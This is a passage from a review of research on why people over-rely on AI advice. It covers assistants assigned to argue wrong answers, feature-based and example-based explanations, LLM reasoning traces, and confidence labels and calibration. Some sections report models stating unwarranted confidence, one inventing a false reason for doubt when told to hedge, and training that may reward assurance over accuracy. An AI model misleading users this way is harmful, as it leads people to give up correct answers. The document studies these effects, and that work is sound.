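In the final conversations of the third experiment, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer to a question that participants had originally answered correctly, so anyone who followed it was over-relying on it. Feedback on a bad assistant reduced the share who did so from 48% to 21%, but feedback on a good assistant was associated with an increase from 38% to 67%. Participants who received feedback on the good assistant had learned that it was reliable, and most then gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of.

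Their decision is easy to defend if we judge the strategy behind it. The good assistant had just been right four times out of four, twice correcting an answer the participant was confident in. Radiologists in the mammogram study faced a similar situation after ten correct suggestions. Learning how accurate a system usually is can protect people from relying on a bad one, but they may still accept a good system's occasional errors.

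Feedback also showed participants their own mistakes. The researchers had picked questions that people had answered confidently, and in the first four conversations half of those answers were wrong. Discovering this may have made participants less confident in their own judgement, and so more willing to follow the assistant. That may explain part of the increase from 38% to 67%, but it doesn't explain the gap between 67% and 21%, because people with good and bad assistants had started out wrong equally often.

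Participants in the first experiment made less use of feedback than they could have. On a two-option question, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because one can choose the opposite answer. Yet after seeing the assistant fail four times in a row, 61% still adopted its answer to a question they were unsure about, even though people with this assistant rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at an average of only 2.5 out of 7.

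### The part played by initial confidence

Participants were harder to persuade when they started out confident, especially if they were also right. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations with AI in which the assistant's record could not explain the result. They estimated that the assistant talked people out of a correct answer 82% of the time when they were 50% confident and 60% of the time when they were 90% confident. For people who started with a wrong answer, the figures were 83% and 77%. Unsure people were therefore about as easy to lead to a wrong answer as to a right one. People who are sure of a correct answer may be harder to mislead because they know something that exposes a false argument.

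However, confidence was a poor guide to who was right. People were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. The researchers had chosen questions that mislead people, so this figure is probably much higher than it would be in everyday use.

Without feedback, people often resisted a false argument but drew no conclusion about the assistant. In the early conversations of the third experiment, assistants persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and of false answers 48% of the time. Yet participants who had just rejected several false arguments were no more sceptical in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

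People who said they knew a lot about physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting wrong arguments in those subjects. People who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking were slightly better.

### Comparison with human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with people recruited as advisers. Across all conversations, participants gave the AI adviser's answer as their final one 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human adviser's. The difference was already present in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. In that conversation, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI followed its advice, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human.

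Reliance on AI advisers rose from 55% when they had been right half the time to 90% when they had always been right. A human adviser's record made no significant difference to reliance. Participants estimated that AI and human advisers with good records had made errors about equally often, but they credited only the AI with reliability.

This doesn't show that people trust AI more than they trust competent people. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the question, and about half the time they had to argue against the answer they had chosen. Their explanations could be poor even when their answer was right. The AI's messages were also about four times as long. A fairer test of trust would compare the AI with a physics teacher on physics questions.

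The argument also seems to matter a lot, since most people who were sure of an answer did not give it up merely because an AI disagreed. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message giving the assigned answer as the assistant's, without any reasons, and 17% of them adopted it. Among those who talked with the assistant, 42% did.

### What the experiments can show about ordinary use

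Jones and colleagues asked questions that had definite answers and that few people care strongly about. Users may hold on to their views more firmly when discussing politics or their own marriage. The participants also earned nothing for being right, and most were students at one US university.

The researchers also told the assistants to defend whatever answer they were assigned, whereas a normal chatbot usually tries to answer correctly and revises its answer if the user finds a mistake. The assistants may therefore have been more persuasive when wrong than a chatbot that unintentionally gives a wrong answer. An assistant that is wrong every time is also unrealistic, but it makes the result without feedback more striking, since a record of occasional errors would be even harder to notice.

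Feedback in daily life is rarely as clear as it was in these experiments. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting errors. A person who follows a chatbot's advice on a job application may wait weeks for the result, and a rejection could have many causes. Five conversations in one sitting also cannot show what people learn over hundreds, some of them about subjects they know well.

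Users can learn how accurate a system is by checking its answers, but people who think it is almost always right seldom check, so they seldom see the errors that would change their minds. Reliance in these experiments was high from the start and fell mainly when participants saw evidence of errors. If everyday users behave the same way, those who overrate a system may keep doing so for a long time.

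### Beliefs formed on older systems

A user can also learn accurately how good a system is and then be wrong about its successor. Dreyfuss and Raux analyse a mathematical model in which AI gradually improves and people judge it by human standards. In the model, people adopt AI too late and then use it even for tasks that humans still do better.

Written rules can also preserve outdated beliefs about AI. Lin examined publishers' AI policies from April 2026. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both warned authors that some models have learned only from material published before a certain date. This is true of a model on its own, but many products now let the model search for current information. Both publishers also described generative AI as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Yet Kelly and colleagues point to gold-medal performance at the world finals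 of a university programming contest, and to AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

None of these sources measures how much people underrate current systems because of experience with older ones. The earlier example, in which an error costs $10 and a check costs $1, shows how this could cost a user money. Suppose she remembers a chatbot that was right 80% of the time, and its successor is right 97% of the time. She expects each check to save her $2 on average, but it saves only $0.30, so she loses $70 by checking 100 answers. Her checks would soon show her that the system had improved, but someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 after a few bad answers would not see that evidence.

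## How explanations and users' own knowledge affect the detection of AI errors

A user who knows how often a system is right still has to work out which of its answers are wrong. Developers often add explanations, hoping that people will notice faulty reasoning and reject the answer, but in many experiments people accepted wrong answers anyway.

To find out why, Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while using an AI's predictions with two common kinds of explanation (*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 2023). They especially wanted to know what made people overrule the AI.

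### Feature-based and example-based explanations

Half the participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from nine facts, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. The other half read online biographies and decided whether each subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The AI was a random forest, a conventional statistical model that combines many decision trees.

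A feature-based explanation shows how much each part of the input contributed to the model's prediction. Chen and colleagues used LIME, a method that approximates the model's behaviour with a weighted sum for inputs similar to a given case. For an income profile, participants saw a bar for each fact, pointing right if the fact raised the predicted income and left if it lowered it. In a biography, they saw words that supported the predicted profession marked in red and words that supported another profession marked in blue.

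The example-based explanations showed participants the two cases in the model's training data that most resembled the current one, along with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

Feature weights describe only how the model reached its prediction. A long bar for age shows that the model relied heavily on age, but users need their own knowledge to judge whether it should have. Examples with true answers also give users new facts about incomes or professions.

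Each participant practised on five cases, then answered 16 more alone. They then saw the same 16 cases in a different order with the AI's predictions, eight with each kind of explanation. The AI was right on ten of the 16, or 62.5%. Its usual accuracy was 80.8% for incomes and 75.4% for biographies, but Chen and colleagues included extra errors to observe overreliance.

### Accuracy with each kind of explanation

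The overall figures below are the ones that Chen and colleagues report. The others follow from their counts of individual decisions.

| | Overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Income:** no AI | 61.1% | 73% | 41% |
| Feature-based explanations | 60.6% | 86% | 18% |
| Example-based explanations | 71.1% | 91% | 38% |
| **Biographies:** no AI | 60.0% | 68% | 47% |
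| Feature-based explanations | 64.4% | 89% | 23% |
| Example-based explanations | 71.2% | 85% | 49% |

With example-based explanations, participants did better on both tasks than they had alone and better than the AI, a result called complementary performance. With feature-based explanations, they got more answers right when the AI was right but far fewer when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

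Overreliance is clearest when a participant answered correctly alone but the AI was wrong. With feature-based explanations, participants gave the right answer again in 42.9% of these cases for incomes and 41.2% for biographies. With example-based explanations, they did so in 50.0% of cases for incomes and 75.0% for biographies. These percentages are the RSR for each group as a whole.

Examples did not help people accept useful corrections. When a participant was initially wrong and the AI was right, final accuracy was lower with examples than with feature weights (66.7% vs. 70.6% for incomes, and 58.3% vs. 72.2% for biographies).

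Examples did help in some cases where both the participant and the AI had been wrong. On the income task, the AI's prediction in these cases confirmed the participant's mistake. Participants still found the right answer in 6 of 21 such cases when they saw examples, compared with 1 of 25 when they saw feature weights.

### Three routes to overruling the AI

Chen and colleagues identified three things that led people to overrule the AI: a strong hunch about the outcome, knowledge of which features matter, and signs that the prediction was unreliable. All three can also lead people to reject a correct prediction.

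Participants with strong hunches generally paid less attention to the AI's output, and when the output matched their hunch they sometimes skipped the explanation. One participant, who knew something about trucking, had a strong hunch about a truck driver's income and ignored the AI's contrary prediction. They said that drivers who haul private goods "are actually paid quite a lot because they have a pretty tough job".

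Another participant correctly overruled the AI after examples helped them see which detail mattered. The AI had classified the subject of a biography as a teacher, but the two similar biographies it was compared with belonged to professors. All three mentioned what the participant called "sophisticated" art venues, so the participant rejected the prediction.

The easiest sign of unreliability to spot was a pair of examples the AI had got wrong. One participant noticed that its predictions for two similar people were "completely off from the actual income". Errors like these give a user reason to doubt the current prediction, even if she knows nothing about the occupation of the person whose income is being predicted.

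The paper's counts suggest that this sign explains most of the examples' advantage in catching errors:

| What participants saw with the AI's wrong prediction | Cases | Right alone | Right with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples that the AI had got wrong | 23 | 65% | 87% |
| Any other pair of examples | 55 | 42% | 25% |
| Feature weights | 78 | 40% | 21% |

Whenever the AI had got both examples wrong, its current prediction was wrong too, so two wrong examples were a warning. Without that warning, wrong predictions misled people who saw examples almost as much as people who saw feature weights.

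Feature weights can also suggest that a prediction is unreliable, for instance when the evidence on each side is about equal. But participants noticed this only twice in the cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong.

### How feature weights weakened correct hunches

Participants who saw feature weights gave up a right answer and followed the AI's wrong prediction 18 times. In eight of these cases they said they had only a weak hunch and deferred to the AI. In six they found the explanation convincing, and in the other four they disagreed with it but followed the AI anyway.

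Since these participants had been right earlier, Chen and colleagues suggest that the explanations disrupted their judgement. One participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less". Another scanned the highlighted words instead of reading the whole biography. The highlighting may therefore have caused some of the self-doubt that led people to accept wrong advice.

Feature weights also made people reject correct predictions they had originally agreed with, which never happened with examples. In most of the six cases, participants changed their minds because they objected to a detail, such as the exact weight of one fact.

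Knowledge is most useful for catching errors when it differs from what the AI has learned, because people who would make the same mistake as the AI have no hunch that its answer is wrong. Participants whose unaided answers agreed more often with the AI's tended to do worse with feature-based explanations (correlations of −0.34 for incomes and −0.41 for biographies).

Chen and colleagues also suggest that examples help people with little knowledge of the subject. The five participants with the lowest unaided accuracy improved from 43.8% to 52.5% when they saw examples. But regression to the mean could explain much of this gain, since the researchers picked these five for their low scores.

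### Preferred and effective explanations

Eleven participants preferred feature-based explanations, ten preferred example-based ones and five had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred feature-based explanations did better with example-based ones. Each person made only eight decisions with each kind of explanation, so some of these differences will be due to chance, but there is no sign that people knew which kind helped them.

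People may prefer feature weights because they are quick to use. Some participants liked how the highlights guided their attention or helped them scan the text faster. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) similarly found that people's opinions of an AI's explanations did not predict how well they performed with them. A company that chooses explanations by asking users what they like may therefore choose the wrong kind.

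### Limits of the think-aloud study

The think-aloud study had no condition in which people saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the prediction alone could have caused the fall in accuracy on the AI's errors (from 41% to 18% for incomes). Two experiments discussed earlier did include this comparison. Highlighted words barely changed RSR in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, and had no significant effect on reliance in the logic experiment by He and colleagues. The think-aloud study's evidence that feature weights caused overreliance is therefore weaker than its evidence that examples worked better than feature weights.

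Even the comparison between the two kinds is uncertain. The 42.9% and 50.0% for incomes are 6 cases out of 14 and 9 out of 18, so one more right answer with feature weights would have made them equal. The difference for biographies is larger, at 7 out of 17 against 15 out of 20. It would be borderline statistically significant (p ≈ 0.05) if the decisions were independent, but the same 13 people made all of them. Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory and advise readers to look at the trends.

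The participants were also an unusual group, mostly researchers, engineers and doctoral students. 73% had graduate degrees, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning, so they may have understood better than most people why an AI's mistakes on similar cases matter. Thinking aloud probably made them more careful too. And because they answered every case a second time, some of the improvement could have come from reconsidering their answers.

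The extra errors made complementary performance easier to achieve. Suppose that participants handled right and wrong predictions exactly as they did in the study, but the AI was right on 80.8% of the income cases, its usual rate. With examples, their accuracy would be:

0.808 × 91% + 0.192 × 38% ≈ 81%

This equals the AI's accuracy on its own. For biographies, the figure is 76%, compared with 75.4% for the AI. With feature weights, participants would score about 73% on both tasks, which is lower than if they always followed the AI.

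### Why other experiments disagree

Larger experiments have not consistently favoured examples. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend and 561 to predict whether an area's main tree type was spruce or fir. Each participant judged each of 32 cases before and after seeing the AI's prediction. Some saw no explanation, while others saw one of four kinds, including similar cases and feature contributions.

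Wang and Yin assessed whether each kind of explanation helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain and trust it to the right degree. For tasks that people knew little about, many explanations did none of these things. When people felt they knew more about the subject, such as reoffending, feature contributions met more of these criteria than other kinds of explanation. An extended version of the study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that this held even when the model was complex.

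Chen and colleagues think the choice of examples explains the different results. Wang and Yin showed only examples that the model had predicted correctly, so participants never saw it fail on a similar case. This fits the counts above, in which examples helped people catch errors mainly when the AI had got both wrong.

Examples without such a warning may even do harm. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) report an experiment with 274 people in which reliance was no better with feature-based explanations, examples or a combination of the two than with advice alone. People who saw examples relied more on wrong advice, although the examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to understand. A user who sees two similar cases that the AI got right may reasonably but wrongly conclude that it is right again.

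By contrast, showing people similar cases improved their decisions the most in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024), an experiment on picking mushrooms with an AI's help. But the effects varied between mushrooms. Explanations seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one.

Adding explanations to an AI's advice improves people's performance only slightly on average. Haag (2026) found this in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which combined results from 27 articles. The comparisons between advice with and without explanations covered 7,706 participants. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Fok and Weld argue that explanations rarely allow a person and an AI working together to outperform both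 the person alone and the AI alone.

### The effort of checking an explanation

People may also ignore explanations because checking them is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. A good explanation lowers that effort, so it should reduce overreliance most when the task is hard to do alone but the explanation is easy to check.

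The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path that crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where finding the way out alone takes much longer, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but worked no better than no explanation. When the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, participants never accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version.

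Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them $0.50 rather than $0.01. In the last study, people chose between working with and without explanations for different amounts of pay. They gave up more pay for explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

This account fits part of what Chen and colleagues found, since people can see at a glance that the AI got two similar cases wrong. But effort can't be the whole explanation, because the study's participants talked through their reasoning and still accepted many wrong predictions.

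Checking is also unusually effective in mazes, because anyone who follows the whole path will discover whether the suggested exit is wrong. By contrast, someone who studies every feature weight in an income prediction still won't know the person's actual income. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that many real explanations give only a rough idea of how a system reached its answer and don't show whether the answer is right.

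### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether such explanations help people who can't easily check the answer themselves.

The researchers used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Participants earned $0.25 each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

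There were 25 people in each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- **Reasoning trace:** the full text that R1 had written before answering
- **Summary:** a short version of the trace by another model, similar to what many chatbots display
- **One-sided explanation:** an argument by another model that the answer was right
- **For and against:** that model's reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong

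| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

According to the paper's introduction, reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in the paper's results, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with one-sided explanations, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with arguments for and against.

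How often people accept wrong answers is a more direct measure of overreliance. Traces hardly changed this rate and one-sided explanations raised it by about four points, but both made people much more likely to accept right answers. Both therefore seem to have helped people a little, although people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

In the table, the difference between how often people accepted right and wrong answers was as large with reasoning traces as with arguments for and against. This doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw traces (46.9% versus 54.2%), but also fewer right ones. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so the drop in accepted wrong answers could easily be due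 to chance.

The three routes that Chen and colleagues describe suggest why this task is so hard. People who can't solve a problem have no strong hunch about the answer and may not know enough to find a mistake in the steps. They then depend on signs that the answer is unreliable, and a defense of the answer is unlikely to contain many.

A list of objections is a weak sign that an answer is wrong, because the researchers asked the model to produce one for every answer, right or wrong. For an integral R1 had solved correctly, the objections included mistakes someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether R1 made that mistake.

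Some features of a language model's answer may help users notice errors more than others. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Similarly, the dermatology physicians discussed earlier usually kept their right answer when none of the model's sources seemed to support its wrong one.

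### Familiar problems and helpful-sounding reasoning

Before seeing each answer, participants in the exam study said whether they knew how to solve the problem. When they thought they might solve it with more time, they judged 47.4% of answers correctly without an explanation and 64.0% with arguments for and against. When they said they could not solve it, the figures were 46.7% and 56.7%.

The pattern reversed when participants said they knew the answer immediately. Without an explanation, 80.0% of their judgements were correct, compared with 61.5% when they saw arguments for and against. Explanations may distract people who already know the answer, as the coloured words seemed to do in the biography task. But the 61.5% could come from as few as 13 judgements, eight of them correct.

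Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated one-sided explanations helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for reasoning traces. However, a different model wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered, so they did not record how R1 reached its answer.

People judged the answer to be right 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful, but only 35.6% of the time when they did not. By the paper's figures, about 45% of the answers with traces rated helpful were wrong, compared with about 56% of those with traces rated unhelpful. Finding a trace helpful was therefore only a weak sign that the answer was right, yet people accepted far more of the answers whose traces they found helpful. Part of this gap in acceptance may be because participants rated each trace after judging the answer, and may have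 called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

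## How confident and fluent answers raise perceived competence

People who can't check an answer may have little to judge it by except how it is written. Psychologists have found that people treat an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy, especially when they don't know how accurate the adviser has been, according to *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026). Length can have a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people found longer peer reviews more persuasive even though they contained no more information.

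Confidence and fluency are some evidence of competence in a person, because someone who knows nothing about a subject will usually struggle to talk about it at length and with assurance. A language model can produce long, assured answers on any subject, whether or not they are right.

### Model confidence and user confidence

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to its chosen letter can be used to measure its confidence. Users normally see only the text, so Steyvers and colleagues asked how much of the information in these probabilities reaches them.

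In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three models are old, dating from 2022 to 2024.

The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

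| Model | Model's confidence | Users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Users were only slightly better than chance at judging whether the models' answers were correct, although the models' probabilities contained a fairly good signal of correctness. People who thought they knew a subject well were not reliably better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it.

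Users also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This result is less telling, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its set right and PaLM2 50%. Even someone who knew the models' usual accuracy might have overestimated it on these questions.

### The effects of wording and length

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer. The models gave a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's responses were typically 115, 34 and 9 words long, respectively. The researchers varied the wording independently of whether the answer was right.

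The 179 participants gave higher estimates when the model sounded more certain and when its explanation was longer. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (0.54) than with only a statement of certainty (0.57). Length may therefore explain part of the AI's advantage over human advisers in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, where the AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans'.

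Hedges do not always reflect real uncertainty either. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and it correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it made up a reason for doubt, adding that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

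### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a model sounded only as sure as its probabilities justified. They reanalysed the second experiment using only the judgements in which the answer's wording matched the model's probability. For example, they kept an answer that began "I am not sure" only if the model had given it a low probability. In these cases, users' estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment.

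This was a simulation, and nobody used a system whose wording was consistently matched. People using such a system might learn to take hedges more seriously, or they might start skipping them.

Matched wording did not help participants choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across those experiments, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Learning that one answer is doubtful doesn't tell a person which of the others is correct.

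A hedge does tell a user which answers to look up, though participants could not look anything up. In the earlier example, a user who checked 40 of 100 answers at random found about 12 of the model's 30 errors. If the model hedges on 40 answers that include 24 of the errors, she will find those 24 by checking the hedged answers instead. Better wording may therefore be most useful to people who can check the answers.

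### Confidence labels on right and wrong advice

Many systems show a confidence score or label next to the answer. Fregosi and colleagues tested the effect of misleading labels. In a two-stage task, 184 people worked on 20 five-option logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right on ten puzzles, and each piece of advice came with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident.

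Fregosi and colleagues call a confidence label calibrated if it is high for right advice or low for wrong advice, and miscalibrated in the reverse cases. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with calibrated labels, but by only 2 points with miscalibrated ones.

The next table shows how often people made each reliance error relative to how often they avoided it, as an odds ratio. A value above 1 means they made the error more often than they avoided it.

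| Label on the advice | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | Rejected right advice when wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 |

A high-confidence label on wrong advice increased overreliance, although people still usually kept their own answers when those were right. A low-confidence label on right advice led people to reject most of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. A system that understates its confidence can therefore also do a lot of harm.

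The 20-point gain came from confidence labels that always showed whether the advice was right, and the 2-point gain came from labels that always showed the opposite. Real systems' labels fall between these extremes, since even a well-calibrated system gives some right answers with low confidence.

Participants rated advice as slightly more useful when its confidence labels were calibrated (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed when confidence and correctness did not match, but people who followed confident advice and ignored the rest would have produced much the same pattern of gains and errors. Ratings differed more between high-confidence labels, which averaged 2.48, and low-confidence labels, which averaged 1.87.

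Every participant also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so a label's effect is hard to separate from the difficulty of its puzzles. This may be why people gave up right answers least often with the medium label, rather than the low one.

### How an AI's confidence affects self-confidence

Seeing an AI's confidence may also change how confident people are in their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people in the US to predict whether each of 120 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made the first 40 predictions alone, the next 40 with an AI and the last 40 alone again. They stated their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also about 80%.

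When the AI appeared, participants' average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's. In the last 40 predictions, their confidence moved part of the way back but was still closer to the AI's than at the start. This happened whether the AI gave advice, shared the decision or made the decision while the participant watched.

Participants' own accuracy did not change significantly and averaged 64%. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI. For them, moving closer to the AI's confidence meant becoming more overconfident. At the start, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident (correlation 0.17), but this tendency had disappeared by the end (0.03).

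Half of the participants learned after each prediction whether it was right. Their confidence moved less than the other participants' did, and in the last stage it was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. The feedback showed them their own accuracy, which was well below the AI's confidence.

However, the experiment had no group that worked without the AI, and the AI's average confidence was the same for everyone. Most people started out less confident than the AI, so anything that raised their confidence, including practice, would have moved them towards it. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above the AI's level became less confident, but some of those drops would probably have happened by chance. A stronger test would compare people who use an AI that is 60% confident with people who use one that is 90% confident, to check whether their self-confidence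 moves in different directions.

If people do absorb an AI's confidence, they might rely on it less, because they would feel surer of their own answers. Among participants who received advice, those with poorer calibration rejected useful corrections more often (correlation 0.34) and accepted harmful ones less often (−0.23). Li and colleagues attribute this to inflated self-confidence. But differences in skill could produce both correlations, as they could in the first study by Ma and colleagues. Li and colleagues counted both errors as shares of all tasks, and less accurate people start with more wrong answers to correct and fewer right answers to give up.

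People's confidence moved even closer to the AI's after they saw its advice. The average difference fell from 8 percentage points for their initial predictions to 3 for their final decisions. They seem to have adopted the AI's confidence along with its answer.

### How well models judge their own answers

A user who adopts a model's stated confidence needs that figure to be accurate. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 how likely their answers were to be right. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

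The size and direction of the error in the models' confidence depended on how difficult the question was. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age. They then estimated the probability that their guess was within a certain number of years of the correct age. The researchers compared these estimates with probabilities from official US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

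When confidence responds only partly to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. People and models both show this pattern, so a model's stated confidence is most inflated on the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

Models that reason at length before answering matched their confidence to their accuracy much better on this test. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models. Their stated confidence also tracked the true probability more closely from question to question, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others. However, the models may have seen the life tables in training, and most questions people ask have no such table.

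A model may also overrate an answer because the answer appears to be its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in. They put the same answer either in the model's part of the conversation or in the user's message, and measured the model's confidence in three ways. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer seemed to be the model's own.

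They repeated this for all four options of each question. Only one option can be right, so the four confidence levels should add up to 100%. When the answers came from the user, the total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the method. When they seemed to be the model's own, the total was between 198% and 315%.

The researchers had inserted every option in turn, so many of these "own" answers were ones the model would not have chosen. But the bias also appeared on questions without fixed options, and in GPT-5.2, whose confidence rose by 8 to 22 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest showing a model its answer as if the user had written it, then asking how confident the model is. By the same logic, a user who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" in the same conversation is likely to get a reply that overstates its confidence.

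OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, so these numbers may not hold for the newest systems.

### Why training may reward assurance

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this further training made the six models they tested more accurate but worse calibrated. Average expected calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and to 0.22 when the models answered in the usual chat format.

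Part of this later training uses human preferences. People compare answers and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer long and confident answers, the chatbot will learn to write them. Steyvers et al. and Michael et al. both suggest this as a cause of overconfidence.

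Whether confident answers get higher ratings than hedged ones depends on how often raters notice errors. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right. Raters give a confident answer 1 point, or 0 if they notice that it is wrong. They find hedging less helpful, so they give a hedged answer 0.8 points whether it is right or wrong. Confident answers then score higher on average if raters notice fewer than 40% of the errors.

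| Errors that raters notice | Average score for a confident answer | Average score for a hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.80 |
| One in five | 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.90 | 0.80 |

Training would favour hedging in the first case and confidence in the second. So raters who over-rely on fluent answers would train the model to write more of them.

A 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, provides some direct evidence for this account. It found that the models that predict human preferences often score confident answers higher, whether or not the answers are correct. Comparing models before and after the later training provides weaker evidence, because that training also includes imitating example answers.

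Steyvers and colleagues offer another explanation, which does not involve preferences. Once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. This would also fit the finding that models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own.

### Developers' rules and test results

Developers' published rules discourage false assurance. In its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models to express uncertainty when it matters to the user. The first version, from 2024, ranked a confident right answer highest and a confident wrong answer lowest, with no answer in between. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for them to be calibrated and open about how confident they are. A model can follow such rules only as far as it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

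OpenAI's own tests show that its models have become more honest about their limits in some ways and less honest in others. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it said the model made fewer misleading claims about its own abilities than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also said the model asks the user for missing information when the answer could change the outcome.

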